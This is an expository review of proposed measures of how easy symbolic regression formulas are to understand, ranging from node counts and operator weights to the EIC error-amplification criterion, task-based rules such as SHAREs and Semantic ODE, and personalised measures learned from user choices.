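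A better reply is that counting nodes also involves a choice of weights, since it gives every symbol a weight of one. Someone who thinks a sine is harder than a plus sign has no reason to prefer equal weights just because they are equal. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar would accept this, as they also criticise size limits and call the measures based on operators a step in the right direction. They object that nobody derived either from an account of how people analyse a formula. Researchers can also estimate weights from data, such as people's answers to quiz questions, instead of setting them by hand.

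### Measuring the curve instead of the symbols

A formula can contain a nonlinear operator and still behave almost like a straight line. *TSGP-2* (2026), a study of nonlinearity in symbolic regression, gives the example (0.2x + 0.5)², which stays within 0.02 of the line 0.2x + 0.27 for x between −1 and 1. *TSGP-2* therefore measures linearity from a formula's outputs, not its symbols, by fitting a linear function to the outputs and calculating how much of their behaviour the fit explains.

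*Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure* (Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog, 2009) introduced an earlier measure of this kind, the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the formula well enough. A straight line has degree 1, a parabola has degree 2, and a curve with many bends needs a high degree. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) specifies that the approximation uses Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for fitting functions over an interval.

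B has order 1 because it is already linear. The order of A depends on the interval and on how close the fit has to be, even though the formula stays the same. For x between 0 and 1, a parabola can stay within 0.01 of sin(sin(x)), so the order is 2 at that tolerance. Between 0 and 100, the formula oscillates between about 0.84 and −0.84 and changes sign 31 times, so a polynomial that follows it needs a degree of at least 31.

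This dependence on the interval makes sense for the measure's original purpose. Vladislavleva and colleagues wanted models with smoother outputs that predict better outside the range of the data. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) explains that overfitted models oscillate a lot, so approximating them takes a polynomial of high degree. This is the statistical reason for preferring simple formulas. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that nonlinearity may matter for that reason, but they do not see how the measure helps anyone understand the model.

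One plausible connection between the order and ease of understanding is that a reader who wants to know roughly how the output responds to an input has an easier time with a nearly straight curve than with one that bends 30 times. But the order describes the curve and gives little information about the formula, so a linear formula with 1,000 variables still has order 1. If one fits a single polynomial to the whole formula, x and ln(e^x) also have the same order, although x is plainly easier to read. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar describe the 2009 definition as recursive and based on the type and order of the operations, so in practice the way a formula is written may affect the result.

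The amount of computation required has also limited the measure's use. Kommenda and colleagues think the order of nonlinearity expresses complexity "rather accurately", but they point out that it is slow to compute, and they designed their own rule to be faster. According to Aldeia, few researchers have adopted the measure. *Relocating Nonlinearity* uses it to describe how nonlinear a problem is, rather than to penalise formulas during the search.

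### Rounding error as a test of structure

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, propose a measure that needs no hand-set weights. They show two formulas fitted to the same data, with R² values of 0.984 and 0.980. One contains a sine of a sine of a cotangent, while the other combines simpler functions in a sum. Both have a length of 20 and a depth of 8, so neither measure distinguishes them. Yu and colleagues argue that the nested formula is "irrational", meaning that its structure makes no physical sense.

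Their test comes from the history of physics. Scientists checked the classic laws with slide rules, which give three or four significant digits, so a law that gave wrong results when rounded would have been of little use to them. The formula 10000x − 9999x fails this test. For x = 1.234, the exact products are 12,340 and 12,338.766. Both round to 12,340 at four digits, so the formula returns 0 instead of 1.234.

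The Effective Information Criterion, or EIC, measures how strongly a formula amplifies such errors. The calculation supposes that every node of the expression tree, including the leaves, adds a small random error in proportion to its value. Each operator also passes on the errors from the nodes directly below it, making them larger or smaller. The amount depends on the condition number κ, the percentage by which the operator's result changes when one of its inputs changes by one per cent:

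| Operation | Condition number κ (ignoring the sign) |
|---|---|
| a × b or a ÷ b | 1 for each input |
| a + b | a / (a + b) for a, and b / (a + b) for b |
| e^u | u |
| sin u | u / tan u |

Addition doesn't amplify relative errors in its inputs when both are positive, because neither condition number κ is larger than 1. If the inputs nearly cancel, a + b is close to zero and both condition numbers become very large.

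The number s says how many times larger the accumulated error at a node is than the error from a single rounding. A leaf has s² = 1. For any other node, Yu and colleagues derive the rule

s² = 1 + Σ κ² s²

where the sum covers the nodes directly below, each with its own κ and s. The 1 is the node's own rounding error and the sum is the error that it inherits. Because κ depends on the values of the variables, they average s² over the data at each node. They then take the square root and its logarithm to base 10. EIC is the largest of these logarithms anywhere in the tree. An EIC of 1 means that the error grows tenfold, which costs about one significant digit.

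In 10000x − 9999x, each product has two leaves below it and κ = 1 for both, so s² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. At the minus sign, the inputs are 10,000 and 9,999 times as large as the result, so these are the condition numbers:

s² = 1 + 10,000² × 3 + 9,999² × 3 ≈ 600 million

The square root is about 24,500 and its logarithm is 4.4. The formula x is a single leaf with an EIC of 0. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but calculating the longer one loses more than four digits of precision.

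Yu and colleagues take the largest value in the tree because a later step can hide an unstable one. In ln(e^x) with x = 100, the exponential has κ = 100 and amplifies the error about a hundredfold. The logarithm then shrinks the error again, so s² is only about 2 at the top of the tree. That value alone would not reveal the unnecessary exponential and logarithm, but EIC, which is based on the largest value, is 2.

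The criterion avoids two weaknesses of other measures. It doesn't require anyone to decide how much more complex a sine is than a plus sign, because the condition numbers follow from the operators and the data. Changing metres to centimetres also doesn't affect the condition numbers, so EIC stays the same as long as the formula keeps its form. If the new units require an extra factor in the formula, EIC can change slightly.

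For A, with x between 0 and 1, the condition number of each sine is at most 1. The inner sine therefore has an s² of at most 2 and the outer one at most 3, so EIC is at most 0.24. The criterion does not penalise nesting as such. Ten nested sines would have an EIC of no more than 0.52 on this interval, whereas Kommenda's rule already gives three nested sines a complexity of 65,536. The criterion does penalise a cotangent of a large number, because such a function greatly amplifies relative error. At x = 1, cot(290x) multiplies the relative error of its input by at least 580.

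B has an EIC of at least 0.24 for any data because the products 2x and 3y each have s² = 3. The criterion therefore never ranks B better than A when the x in A lies between 0 and 1. For this pair, its ranking agrees with the node count and contradicts Kommenda's rule.

### The gap between known laws and discovered formulas

Yu and colleagues calculated EIC for 133 known formulas from the SRBench benchmark, 119 from the Feynman set of physics equations and 14 from the Strogatz set of differential equations. They then ran 17 symbolic regression methods on data from these formulas, ten times per problem, and left out every result with an R² below 0.8 on the test data.

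The known formulas typically have an EIC below 1. PySR's formulas are about as short, but their EIC averages around 2, so they amplify rounding error more than ten times as much. Some discovered formulas reach 6 to 8, and Yu and colleagues left one method, SBP-GP, out of their chart because its values were so high. Formulas that large language models wrote for another benchmark also had much higher values than the physical laws.

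Longer formulas often did not have higher EIC. AIFeynman2 produced the longest formulas but had only a moderate EIC, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the way it breaks a problem into physically meaningful parts. DSR and RSRM had the lowest EIC. Their designers had banned certain combinations, such as trigonometric functions inside one another, and the two methods' formulas were less accurate. Yu and colleagues see this as a reason to use a graded penalty in a search instead of a ban.

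The gap is good evidence that a short formula can have a badly behaved structure, but weaker evidence that EIC measures what distinguishes physical laws from other formulas. Many physics formulas consist mainly of products and quotients. In a formula with only these operations, every condition number is 1, so s² equals the number of nodes and EIC cannot reach 1 until there are about 100 nodes. Many physical laws are therefore almost guaranteed a low EIC, however easy or hard they are to understand.

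The comparison is also between correct laws and approximations. A search that recovers a law in its usual form gets the same EIC as the law, so the gap must come from runs that found a different formula or wrote the law differently. With a threshold of 0.8, some of those formulas may leave up to a fifth of the variation unexplained. In a conference summary of *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, Yu and colleagues conclude that many machine-discovered formulas may explain poorly how variables relate. This conclusion concerns whether the formulas are correct, and an incorrect formula can still be easy to read.

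### Is a stable formula a readable one?

The two properties overlap in some cases. A reader who works through an unstable formula by hand, or with a calculator that shows few digits, can follow every step correctly and still get a wrong answer. Cancellation also makes the parts of a formula misleading. A reader who sees 10000x − 9999x might think that two large effects are at work, when the expression just equals x. Instability of this kind makes a formula less decomposable, because the separate terms mean nothing on their own.

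But a formula that everyone can read may be unstable. Converting a temperature T from kelvin to degrees Celsius takes one subtraction, T − 273.15. At 273.25 K, a tenth of a degree above freezing, this subtraction amplifies rounding error almost 3,900 times, for an EIC of 3.6. Because the criterion averages squares, a few such points can dominate the result. Even if only one measurement in a hundred were at this temperature and the rest added almost nothing, the EIC would be about 2.6, well above that of a typical physical law. If all the temperatures came from a furnace, the same subtraction would have a low EIC, but it would be no easier to read.

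An unreadable formula may also be stable. PySR's long formula for the aluminium curve is

y = 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1

At a strain of 0.01, no node in this formula amplifies rounding error more than about sevenfold. That corresponds to an EIC of about 0.9, which is within the usual range for physical laws. At zero strain, the EIC rises to about 3.8, mainly because the last step subtracts 88.1 from 88.8. If a reader struggles with the formula, the exponential inside two cosines, which is there at every strain, is a more likely cause than this subtraction.

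EIC is therefore better suited to detecting steps that magnify small errors than to measuring how hard a formula is to read. Node counts miss these steps, and so does a polynomial fitted only to the final curve. The definition of EIC doesn't establish whether people also find formulas without such steps easier. Yu and colleagues put that question to 108 volunteers from science and engineering.

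## The view that difficulty depends on what the reader wants to work out

Node counts, operator weights and EIC each give a formula one score, whatever the reader intends to do with it. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, who work on machine learning at the University of Cambridge, think a measure should start from the analysis the reader will carry out. In their view, the same formula can be easy to use for one analysis and hard to use for another.

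For the formula sin(xy), an example not taken from the paper, the range of the output is easy to work out if x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Their product also lies between 0 and 1, so the sine lies between 0 and about 0.84. The effect of doubling x is much harder to work out, because it depends on the starting value of xy. Doubling x nearly doubles the output if xy starts at 0.1, but reduces it from 1 to 0 if xy starts at π/2.

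Three papers develop this argument, each relying less on formulas than the one before. Kacprzyk recalls that he began by discovering equations from data, but found that "fitting an equation is usually not the end of the story". He then turned to equations simple enough to analyse, and later to models that have no equation.

### Two rules for building a formula

In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar draw on psychological research into problem solving. They assume that people often understand a complicated expression by taking it apart, understanding the pieces and then working out how the pieces interact. Two rules describe the formulas for which this should work:

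- The one-variable rule: any function of a single variable is transparent, and applying such a function to a transparent expression gives another transparent expression.
- The no-sharing rule: adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives a transparent expression, provided that they have no variable in common.

"Transparent" means that a person can understand the model without further explanation. As a concrete task, the two authors suggest finding the range of the output, given a range for every input. Interval arithmetic does this one part of the formula at a time. If x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, then x + y lies between 3 and 7, and x/y lies between 0.25 (1 divided by 4) and 1.5 (3 divided by 2). Both ranges are exact because x and y can vary independently.

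If we replace y with 1 + x, which also lies between 2 and 4, the same arithmetic gives 0.25 to 1.5 for x/(1 + x). But x can't be 1 in the numerator and 3 in the denominator, and the true range is 0.5 to 0.75. The piecemeal range is correct in that it contains the true one, but it is five times as wide, so the reader learns little from it.

Rewriting the formula as 1 − 1/(1 + x) solves the problem. The sum 1 + x lies between 2 and 4, so its reciprocal lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.5 to 0.75. The rewritten formula is easier for this task even though it has seven nodes and the original has five.

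The one-variable rule needs slightly more care, because the reader has to know where the function is highest and lowest. If an expression ranges from −1 to 2, its square ranges from 0 to 4, not from 1 to 4. A plot of the function shows this immediately.

A program can check the no-sharing rule very quickly, because it only has to confirm that no variable appears twice in the formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar report that 86 of 100 equations from the Feynman set can be written in a form that follows both rules. The equation for torque, τ = rF sin θ, follows them. The law of cosines in its usual form breaks the no-sharing rule because two of the side lengths each appear twice.

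Some equations need rewriting first. The frequency ω of light from a moving source is

ω = ω₀ (1 + v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where ω₀ is the frequency that the source emits, v its speed and c the speed of light. The speed v appears twice, so it is hard to see from the symbols how a change in v affects ω. But v only ever appears divided by c, so one can write the equation as ω = s(v/c) ω₀ and plot the function s.

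The fact that 86 of the 100 equations satisfy the rules is good evidence that the rules allow most textbook physics, but it is not evidence that people find those 86 easier than the other 14.

### Plotting what a formula describes badly

The one-variable rule gives a plotted curve the same standing as a named function such as the sine. The case for this comes from PySR's formulas for the aluminium curve. The last column, calculated from the formulas, gives the stress that each one predicts before the machine has stretched the metal at all:

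| Size | Formula | R² | Stress at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.3e^(−x) | 0.163 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 − 285x | 0.529 | 78.8 |
| 6 | 74.9 cos(7.78x) | 0.733 | 74.9 |
| 8 | 71.2 cos(x / (x − 0.277)) | 0.750 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 147 cos(8.58x − 0.429) − 71.5 | 0.770 | 62.2 |
| 11 | −428x + 428 cos(0.0711 log x) − 324 | 0.836 | undefined |
| 15 | 428 cos(3.31x − 0.0751 log(1.16x)) − 320 | 0.933 | undefined |
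| 18 | 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1 | 0.970 | 0.7 |

An unstretched bar is under no stress, but the five shortest formulas do not give zero stress at zero strain, so they miss the steep elastic segment at the start of the curve. Someone reading the formulas would notice this only if they thought to substitute zero. On a plot, the gap between the formula and the data is obvious, and so are the parts of the measured curve: a straight rise while the metal is elastic, a bend at the yield strength, and a long stretch in which the metal deforms permanently.

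However, the longest formula also has only one variable, so anyone can plot it too, and with an R² of 0.970 the plot would look much like the data. The example shows that a plot is easier to read than a long string of symbols, but not that the formula behind the plot has to be short or that there shouldn't be a formula at all.

Plotting alone is not enough when there are several inputs, so Kacprzyk and van der Schaar designed a type of model for this case, the shape arithmetic expression, or SHARE. It is a formula that joins variables by arithmetic but may also contain freely shaped curves of one variable. A small neural network learns each curve from the data, and the reader sees the curve as a plot beside the formula. Older models of this kind, called generalised additive models, can only add such curves together. On data from the torque equation, which multiplies its inputs, an additive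 model reached an R² of 0.760. The search for SHAREs found τ = rF s(θ), with an R² of 0.999 and a curve s that matches the sine.

A transparent SHARE follows both rules, contains no constants and never places one curve directly inside another. With n variables, it can therefore have at most 4n − 2 nodes, which is ten for three variables. Because these conditions limit the size, nobody has to choose a limit such as 20 or 30 nodes.

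A simulated experiment with heated ice shows best what a reader might gain. The inputs are the mass m of the ice, its starting temperature t₀ (between −100 and 0 °C) and the energy E that heats it, and the output is the final temperature. With a limit of 40 nodes, PySR's most accurate formula reached an R² of 0.867 and contained an exponential of an exponential of a cosine. One SHARE reached 0.999:

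t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀))

The curve s₂ is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.49, close to the half calorie needed to warm a gram of ice by one degree. The curve s₁ rises, stays flat at 0 °C, rises again, stays flat at 100 °C and rises once more. The flat stretches correspond to melting and boiling, and their widths give the energy each requires. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar read off 78.85 calories per gram for melting and 540.91 for boiling, against true values of 79.72 and 540.00.

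A knowledgeable person can extract physical facts from this curve that would be very hard to find in the 40-node formula. But the people who extracted them had simulated the data themselves and knew what to look for.

### Changing one input at a time

In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) build a measure around a task other than finding the range of the output. In this task, which they call single-feature global perturbation analysis, the reader works out how changing one input affects the output in general, rather than in one particular case. Physicists do this when they say that doubling the force doubles the torque, whatever the angle and the length of the arm, and users of medical risk scores do it when they say that ten more years of age add a fixed number of points.

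The measure expresses how hard a given formula is to analyse in this way. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that the number of terms and tree depth often don't capture this difficulty. They derive the measure from a mathematical framework that generalises what physicists and users of risk scores already do. The framework also provides constraints on the formulas.

A formula from the Feynman set makes the conflict with size clear. The power that an accelerating charge radiates is

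P = q²a² / (6πεc³)

where q is the charge and a its acceleration. With a power operator, the formula has 17 nodes. Yet doubling the acceleration always quadruples the power, and nobody needs to know the other values to say so. The formula sin(xy) has four nodes and allows no such statement. A measure of how hard this task is should rank the radiation formula as the easier of the two, while a node count ranks it as far harder.

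The no-sharing rule doesn't distinguish between these two formulas, because neither repeats a variable. A rule derived from one task can therefore be uninformative about another, even when the same researchers propose both.

The kind of change also matters. In formula B from the earlier sections, 2x + 3y + z, raising x by 1 always adds 2 to the output, but the effect of doubling x depends on how large x was. In the radiation formula, doubling has a fixed effect and adding 1 does not. A formula that makes it easy to work out the effect of one kind of change can therefore make it hard to work out the effect of another.

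### Symbols and behaviour

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *No Equations Needed*, take the argument furthest. They consider differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes instead of its value. A standard example is logistic growth, which can describe a population with limited food:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x/2.8)

This arrangement of symbols is what they call the syntactic representation. The semantic representation is a description of what x does over time:

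- From a start between 0 and 1.4, x grows faster and faster until it reaches 1.4, then more and more slowly towards 2.8.
- From a start between 1.4 and 2.8, x grows more and more slowly towards 2.8.
- From a start above 2.8, x falls towards 2.8.

The formula has only seven nodes, but the reader still has to work out that the rate is zero when x is 2.8 and highest when x is 1.4. With a longer equation, this analysis may take a lot of time and expertise, or be impossible.

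Kacprzyk and van der Schaar assume that people who look for such an equation mainly want the description, and that the equation is just a way of getting it. If so, a program might as well learn the description directly. Theirs, called Semantic ODE, works in three steps:

1. It chooses the overall shape of the curve for each starting value, as a sequence of pieces. Each piece rises or falls and curves upwards or downwards, and the last one may level off.
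2. It learns how the numbers that describe the shape depend on the starting value. These include the time and height of each turning point and the level at which the curve ends up.
3. It constructs a smooth curve that fits the description. The formula for this curve can be very complicated, because nobody has to read it.

The division into shapes and numbers comes from an earlier forecasting method by the same group. The van der Schaar Lab describes that method as a way to understand a forecast's trends first and then its more detailed properties.

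The main test uses data on the concentration of a drug in the blood. The comparison is with SINDy, a popular program that writes the rate of change as a weighted sum of terms from a fixed list. The programs learned from measurements up to time 1, and the last column gives their errors after that:

| Model | Error up to time 1 | Error after time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, 1 term | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| SINDy, up to 2 terms | 0.112 | 0.054 |
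| SINDy, up to 5 terms | 0.101 | 16.850 |
| SINDy, up to 10 terms | 0.029 | 18.686 |
| SINDy, up to 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.577 |
| Semantic ODE | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Semantic ODE, final level set to 0 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The one-term equation gives the concentration's rate of change as −3.06xt, where x is the concentration and t the time. It is easy to analyse because the rate is never positive, so the concentration can only fall. But the measured concentration first rises to a peak, and doctors may need the height and time of that peak to set a dose.

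The two-term equation gives the rate as 5.56 − 43.10xt. The concentration therefore peaks when xt reaches 0.129, then falls roughly as 0.129/t. Few people would see that at a glance, although the equation is very short. The 15-term equation is very hard to interpret. At time 0, its terms without x add up to about 48, even though two of them are in the millions.

In Semantic ODE's description, the concentration rises to a peak, falls, and then levels off. The height of the peak increases linearly from 0.6 to 1.3 as the starting value increases. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar noticed from the description that the final level was close to zero but not exactly there, which is biologically wrong. They set it to zero and retrained the model, and the error after time 1 fell by more than half.

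This correction is the most persuasive part of the three papers, because somebody used a description to find and fix a fault. The experiment also shows that a program can learn a description directly and still predict well. It is less certain whether other people would find the description easier to understand than a short equation, because they would have to learn what each of its four panels of curves means. The panels show how the times, heights, slopes and long-term properties vary with the starting value.

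Some behaviour also has a short formula but no short description. The damped pendulum, e^(−x) cos(6x), never stops changing direction. Semantic ODE can't describe this motion over unlimited time, as the formula does, because it can only handle a finite number of pieces. The program also handles only one changing quantity, but *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), Kacprzyk's doctoral thesis, extends it to several.

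### Is every plotted curve easy to read?

The one-variable rule treats any formula with a single variable as fully transparent, including e^(sin √x), which Kommenda and colleagues offered as an example of a complex formula. That seems reasonable for this formula, since a plot shows a wave between 0.37 and 2.72 whose crests get further apart. But the rule would also treat a curve with a hundred jagged steps as fully transparent.

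Kacprzyk and van der Schaar found two such curves, which they call "very jagged", when they fitted an additive model to the ice data, and they had difficulty learning anything from them. They concede that the assumption is too strong in some settings, and they trained their own networks in ways that favour smooth curves. They also suggest limiting the number of bends, but this amounts to a complexity measure for curves, much like the order of nonlinearity.

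People can misread even a smooth curve. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar use the equation for light from a moving source to show how a plot helps, but they make a small error in describing the curve of s. They say it bends downwards at first and upwards after v/c = 0, whereas differentiating the formula puts the change at v/c = −0.5.

The symbols also show an exact relationship that few readers would discover by looking at the curve. The function s simplifies to √((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)), so reversing the sign of v gives the reciprocal. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, for example, the frequency doubles if the source is approaching and halves if it is receding.

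Another difficulty is that the two rules only accept or reject a formula, while a search has to rank its candidates. The rules accept both sin(sin(x)) and 2x + 3y + z. To rank the SHAREs on a Pareto front, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar count the plotted curves, because they expect models with fewer curves to take less time to understand. As a SHARE, sin(sin(x)) needs one curve. The sum needs two, because SHAREs don't allow constants, so 2x and 3y must each become a curve. By this count, the nested sines are again simpler than the sum. This matters less than it did for node counts, because a reader who sees two straight lines can write them back as 2x and 3y.

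### Who decides on the task?

A measure based on a task is useful only if somebody knows the task before the search begins. A pharmacologist who wants to set doses probably knows it and can ask for a model in which the peak is easy to find. A physicist exploring new data may first want to check the range of a formula, then vary one input, and then combine the formula with another law. A plotted curve helps little with that last step. A search could report a separate score for each task, but the user would still have to decide which score matters when the scores rank models differently.

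The papers' claims about ease of understanding come from reasoning about tasks, supported by the authors' own reading of their models. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar mark the questions about human subjects as not applicable in the submission checklist for *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, and the drug experiment measures prediction error.

A quiz could test this view's predictions. The formulas x/(1 + x) and x/(1 + y) have the same number of nodes and the same operators in the same places, so node counts and Kommenda's rule give them the same score. If the no-sharing rule is right, people who have to find the range of the output should make more mistakes with x/(1 + x). If they only have to calculate an output, x/(1 + x) should be no harder and perhaps slightly easier, because they have one input to keep track of instead of two.

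## The view that difficulty depends on who is reading

A measure built around a task still gives a formula the same score for every reader. Under the no-sharing rule, x/(1 + x) is hard to analyse because x appears twice. But a biochemist will recognise it as the saturation curve that describes many enzymes, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Because the curve always rises, the biochemist can find the range of the output from its two end values alone.

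On this view, how easy a formula is to understand depends on the reader's training, field and familiarity with its patterns, so no fixed measure can suit everyone. Aldeia cites a related criticism from 2018 that size is a vague notion of interpretability and may give poor results on some problems in specialised fields.

The case against fixed measures of complexity depends on readers disagreeing about which of two formulas is easier. A search only has to rank formulas correctly by difficulty. If a mathematician finds every formula easier than a beginner does but ranks them in the same order, one measure can serve both, and they will just choose different points on the Pareto front.

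### What training changes

Training changes how people see an expression. Marghetis, Landy and Goldstone (2016), in *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations*, tested 150 adults online. They first gave participants two sums such as 4 + 3 × 2 + 1 to find out who knew that multiplication comes before addition. Of the 124 people whose results they analysed, 78 knew this and 46 did not.

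The participants then saw evenly spaced expressions such as w + a × c + f. After three seconds, two neighbouring letters turned red or blue, and the participants had to decide whether the colours matched, which takes no algebra. People who knew the rule were more accurate when a multiplication sign joined the letters, while the others were more accurate when a plus sign did. Both effects were small, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Among those who knew the rule, people who showed a larger effect were also better at judging whether two expressions were equivalent.

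The 1999 study *Perceiving Structure in Mathematical Expressions* also supports this view. After seeing an equation, experienced users of mathematics recognised complete parts of it more easily than fragments that cut across its structure. If trained readers take in terms such as 2x as single units, then 2x + 3y + z has three units for them, even though it has nine nodes. A beginner may have to read the symbols one by one.

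Experts also look at different things than novices do. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an experiment in which Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of undergraduates and mathematicians who were checking proofs. The undergraduates spent more of their time on the formulas than the mathematicians, who spent more of theirs checking whether each step followed from the last. All the mathematicians rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, but the undergraduates did so only about half the time.

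None of these researchers asked people to rank formulas by difficulty, so the experiments show that readers differ but not that they would disagree about the ranking.

### Learning a measure from one reader's choices

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, let each user teach the search what to count as easy. Their method, ML-PIE, runs a genetic search and a short questionnaire at the same time:

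1. The search starts with 256 random formulas and improves them over 50 generations. No formula may have more than 25 nodes.
2. Meanwhile, the user sees two formulas from the search and clicks on the one that seems more interpretable. Two more then appear.
3. After each click, a neural network adjusts its estimate of what this user finds interpretable.
4. The search uses the network's estimate as its second objective, alongside accuracy. Formulas of the kind the user prefers become more likely to survive.

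The search takes about ten minutes and runs without waiting for the user. It produces a Pareto front of accuracy against the user's own measure.

The network receives only six numbers about each formula: its size, the number of operations, the number of non-arithmetic operations, the length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations, the number of constants and the number of different variables. For formula A, sin(sin(x)), these are 3, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 1. For formula B, 2x + 3y + z, they are 9, 4, 0, 0, 2 and 3. The network can therefore learn to favour A for a user who dislikes long formulas and B for one who dislikes nested functions, without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

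It learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when its scores contradict the user:

loss = l × (score of the first formula − score of the second)

Here l is −1 if the user picked the first formula and 1 otherwise. Suppose B is the first formula, the network scores B at 0.2 and A at 0.5, and the user picks B. The loss is then −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. Reducing it requires raising B's score relative to A's. The scores are meaningful only as a ranking.

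To make good use of each click, the program shows the formulas whose scores are least certain. It measures uncertainty by having the network score every formula ten times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and checking how widely the scores vary. Before the first click, the network trains briefly on 100 random formulas scored by a general measure that Virgolin and other researchers derived from their survey of 334 people.

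The six numbers leave out much of what is supposed to make readers differ. For example, d/t and t/d have the same six numbers, so the network must give them the same score, but a reader who knows that d is a distance and t a time will recognise the first as a speed.

### What 61 students preferred

Virgolin and colleagues recruited 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. The students completed 49 sessions on house prices in Boston and 45 on credit approvals in Germany. They made at least 100 choices in about half of the sessions.

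To see how far the students agreed, the researchers used each student's trained network to rank about 9,000 formulas. They compared the rankings by Spearman's footrule, which is 0 for identical orders and averages 1 for unrelated ones. Two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average, so a typical formula's positions in the two rankings were about 390 places apart, compared with 3,000 for unrelated orders. The networks' rankings differed more from the survey-based measure (0.20, about 600 places) and from size (0.25, about 750 places) than from each other.

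Most students therefore had much the same idea of an interpretable formula, and size did not match it very well. Some pairs of students disagreed far more than the average, which Virgolin and colleagues take as a reason to personalise, but careless clicking and randomness in the training could also produce such differences. A second session with each student would have shown how much of the disagreement was stable. The design may have made the students look more alike than they were, because every network had the same six inputs and a similar start. The screen also showed each formula's size beside it, which may have encouraged some students to choose the smaller formula.

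At the end of each session, the students compared formulas from their own search with equally accurate ones from searches that had used size or the survey-based measure, without knowing which were which. For formulas in the middle of the front, the measure made almost no difference. For more complex formulas, the students favoured their own in three of four comparisons. On the Boston data, they favoured their own by almost 15 per cent over those found with the survey-based measure and by 20 per cent over those found with size. On the German data, they favoured their own by 10 per cent over those found with the survey-based measure, but preferred those found with size by about 7 per cent. Virgolin and colleagues point out that the German formulas were mostly plain sums and differences, for which counting symbols seems to be enough.

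They call the overall preference "only marginal", and it may not come from personalisation. The students' rankings were closer to one another than to either fixed measure, so a single measure based on their average taste might have done just as well. A test could offer each student a choice between a formula tailored to them and one tailored to another student, but the study compared tailored formulas only with ones based on fixed measures.

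### Simulated users and how much they had to answer

Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, examined the method in more detail. They wanted it to work for models other than formulas, so they replaced the six numbers with more general descriptions, or encodings, of the expression tree. The last column gives the length of each encoding for the 13 variables of the Boston data, calculated from their formulas:

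| Encoding | What the network receives | Numbers per formula |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | How often each operator, each variable and any constant occurs, plus three figures for the tree's shape | 24 |
| Level-wise counts | The same counts for each level of the tree, plus the shape figures | 87 |
| One-hot | Which symbol stands at each position in the tree | 315 |

Only the one-hot encoding can tell d/t from t/d. The other two record one division, one d and one t in both cases.

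Before involving people, Nadizar and colleagues simulated five kinds of user. One always preferred the smaller formula, and another followed the survey-based measure. The other three used random weights, with one weight for each symbol, for each symbol at each level of the tree, or for each symbol at each exact position. The simulated users answered up to 150 questions, and the network then ranked 300 formulas it had not seen.

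The counts encoding generally did best, although the differences were not statistically significant. It was sufficient for the user who cared only about size but stopped improving for the user who cared about exact positions. The one-hot encoding could learn the second user's taste better, but only with many more answers. Starting from a general measure helped only for the first 20 to 25 answers. Choosing the most uncertain formulas, as the 2021 version did, was usually no better than choosing at random. When Nadizar and colleagues extended one experiment to 1,000 answers, choosing the most uncertain formulas became better than random choice only after 200 to 400 answers.

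They then ran the full search with three of the simulated users, who answered every five seconds. The users' tastes affected how accurate the formulas were at a given position on the front, with significant differences in 7 of 10 comparisons on new data. Whether a user answered slowly at first and quickly later, or the other way round, made no significant difference. At one answer every five seconds, a user gives about 120 answers in a ten-minute search, but real people turned out to be much slower.

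### The blind test with real users

Nadizar and colleagues recruited 42 computer science and engineering students in Trieste, without reward, and asked each to complete one session on the Boston data and one on the heating needs of buildings. Both sessions used the counts encoding and randomly chosen pairs. Afterwards, the students saw four pairs of formulas for each dataset. One formula in each pair came from the student's own search, and the other had similar accuracy and came from a search that used size or the survey-based measure. The students could also call the two equal.

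On average, they preferred the formulas from the fixed measures. This was the opposite of what the 2021 results suggested, because these formulas came from the complex end of the front, where personalisation had seemed to help most.

Nadizar and colleagues mainly blame a lack of feedback. The students gave barely 50 answers per session, about half as many as in 2021, and the network often failed to predict their next choice. The network also had more to learn, with about two answers for each number in its input on the Boston data, compared with about 17 in 2021. In the simulations, too, fewer than 50 answers were typically not enough to rank formulas well.

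This explanation is plausible, so the test is weak evidence against personal measures in general. The formulas described as tailored to a student came from a network that had not yet learned the student's preferences. Nadizar and colleagues add that students who gave many answers tended to prefer the formulas tailored to them. But students chose how many answers to give, so those who gave more may have been more attentive or had tastes that were easier to learn.

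A fixed measure requires no answers from users, so a personal one has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to train. An engineer who will use a formula for years may gladly answer 200 questions, but an unpaid volunteer evidently won't. One compromise, which Virgolin and colleagues mention as an option, is to start from the average preferences of earlier users and adjust them using a new user's answers. The close agreement among their students suggests that few answers would then be needed.

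Neither study tested whether a reader's field matters. The participants were not experts in housing, credit or heating, and Virgolin and colleagues did not tell those in the 2021 study what the variables meant. A biochemist who sees x₃/(1 + x₃) has less reason to think of enzymes without knowing that x₃ is a concentration.

### Letting the reader choose, or explaining the formula

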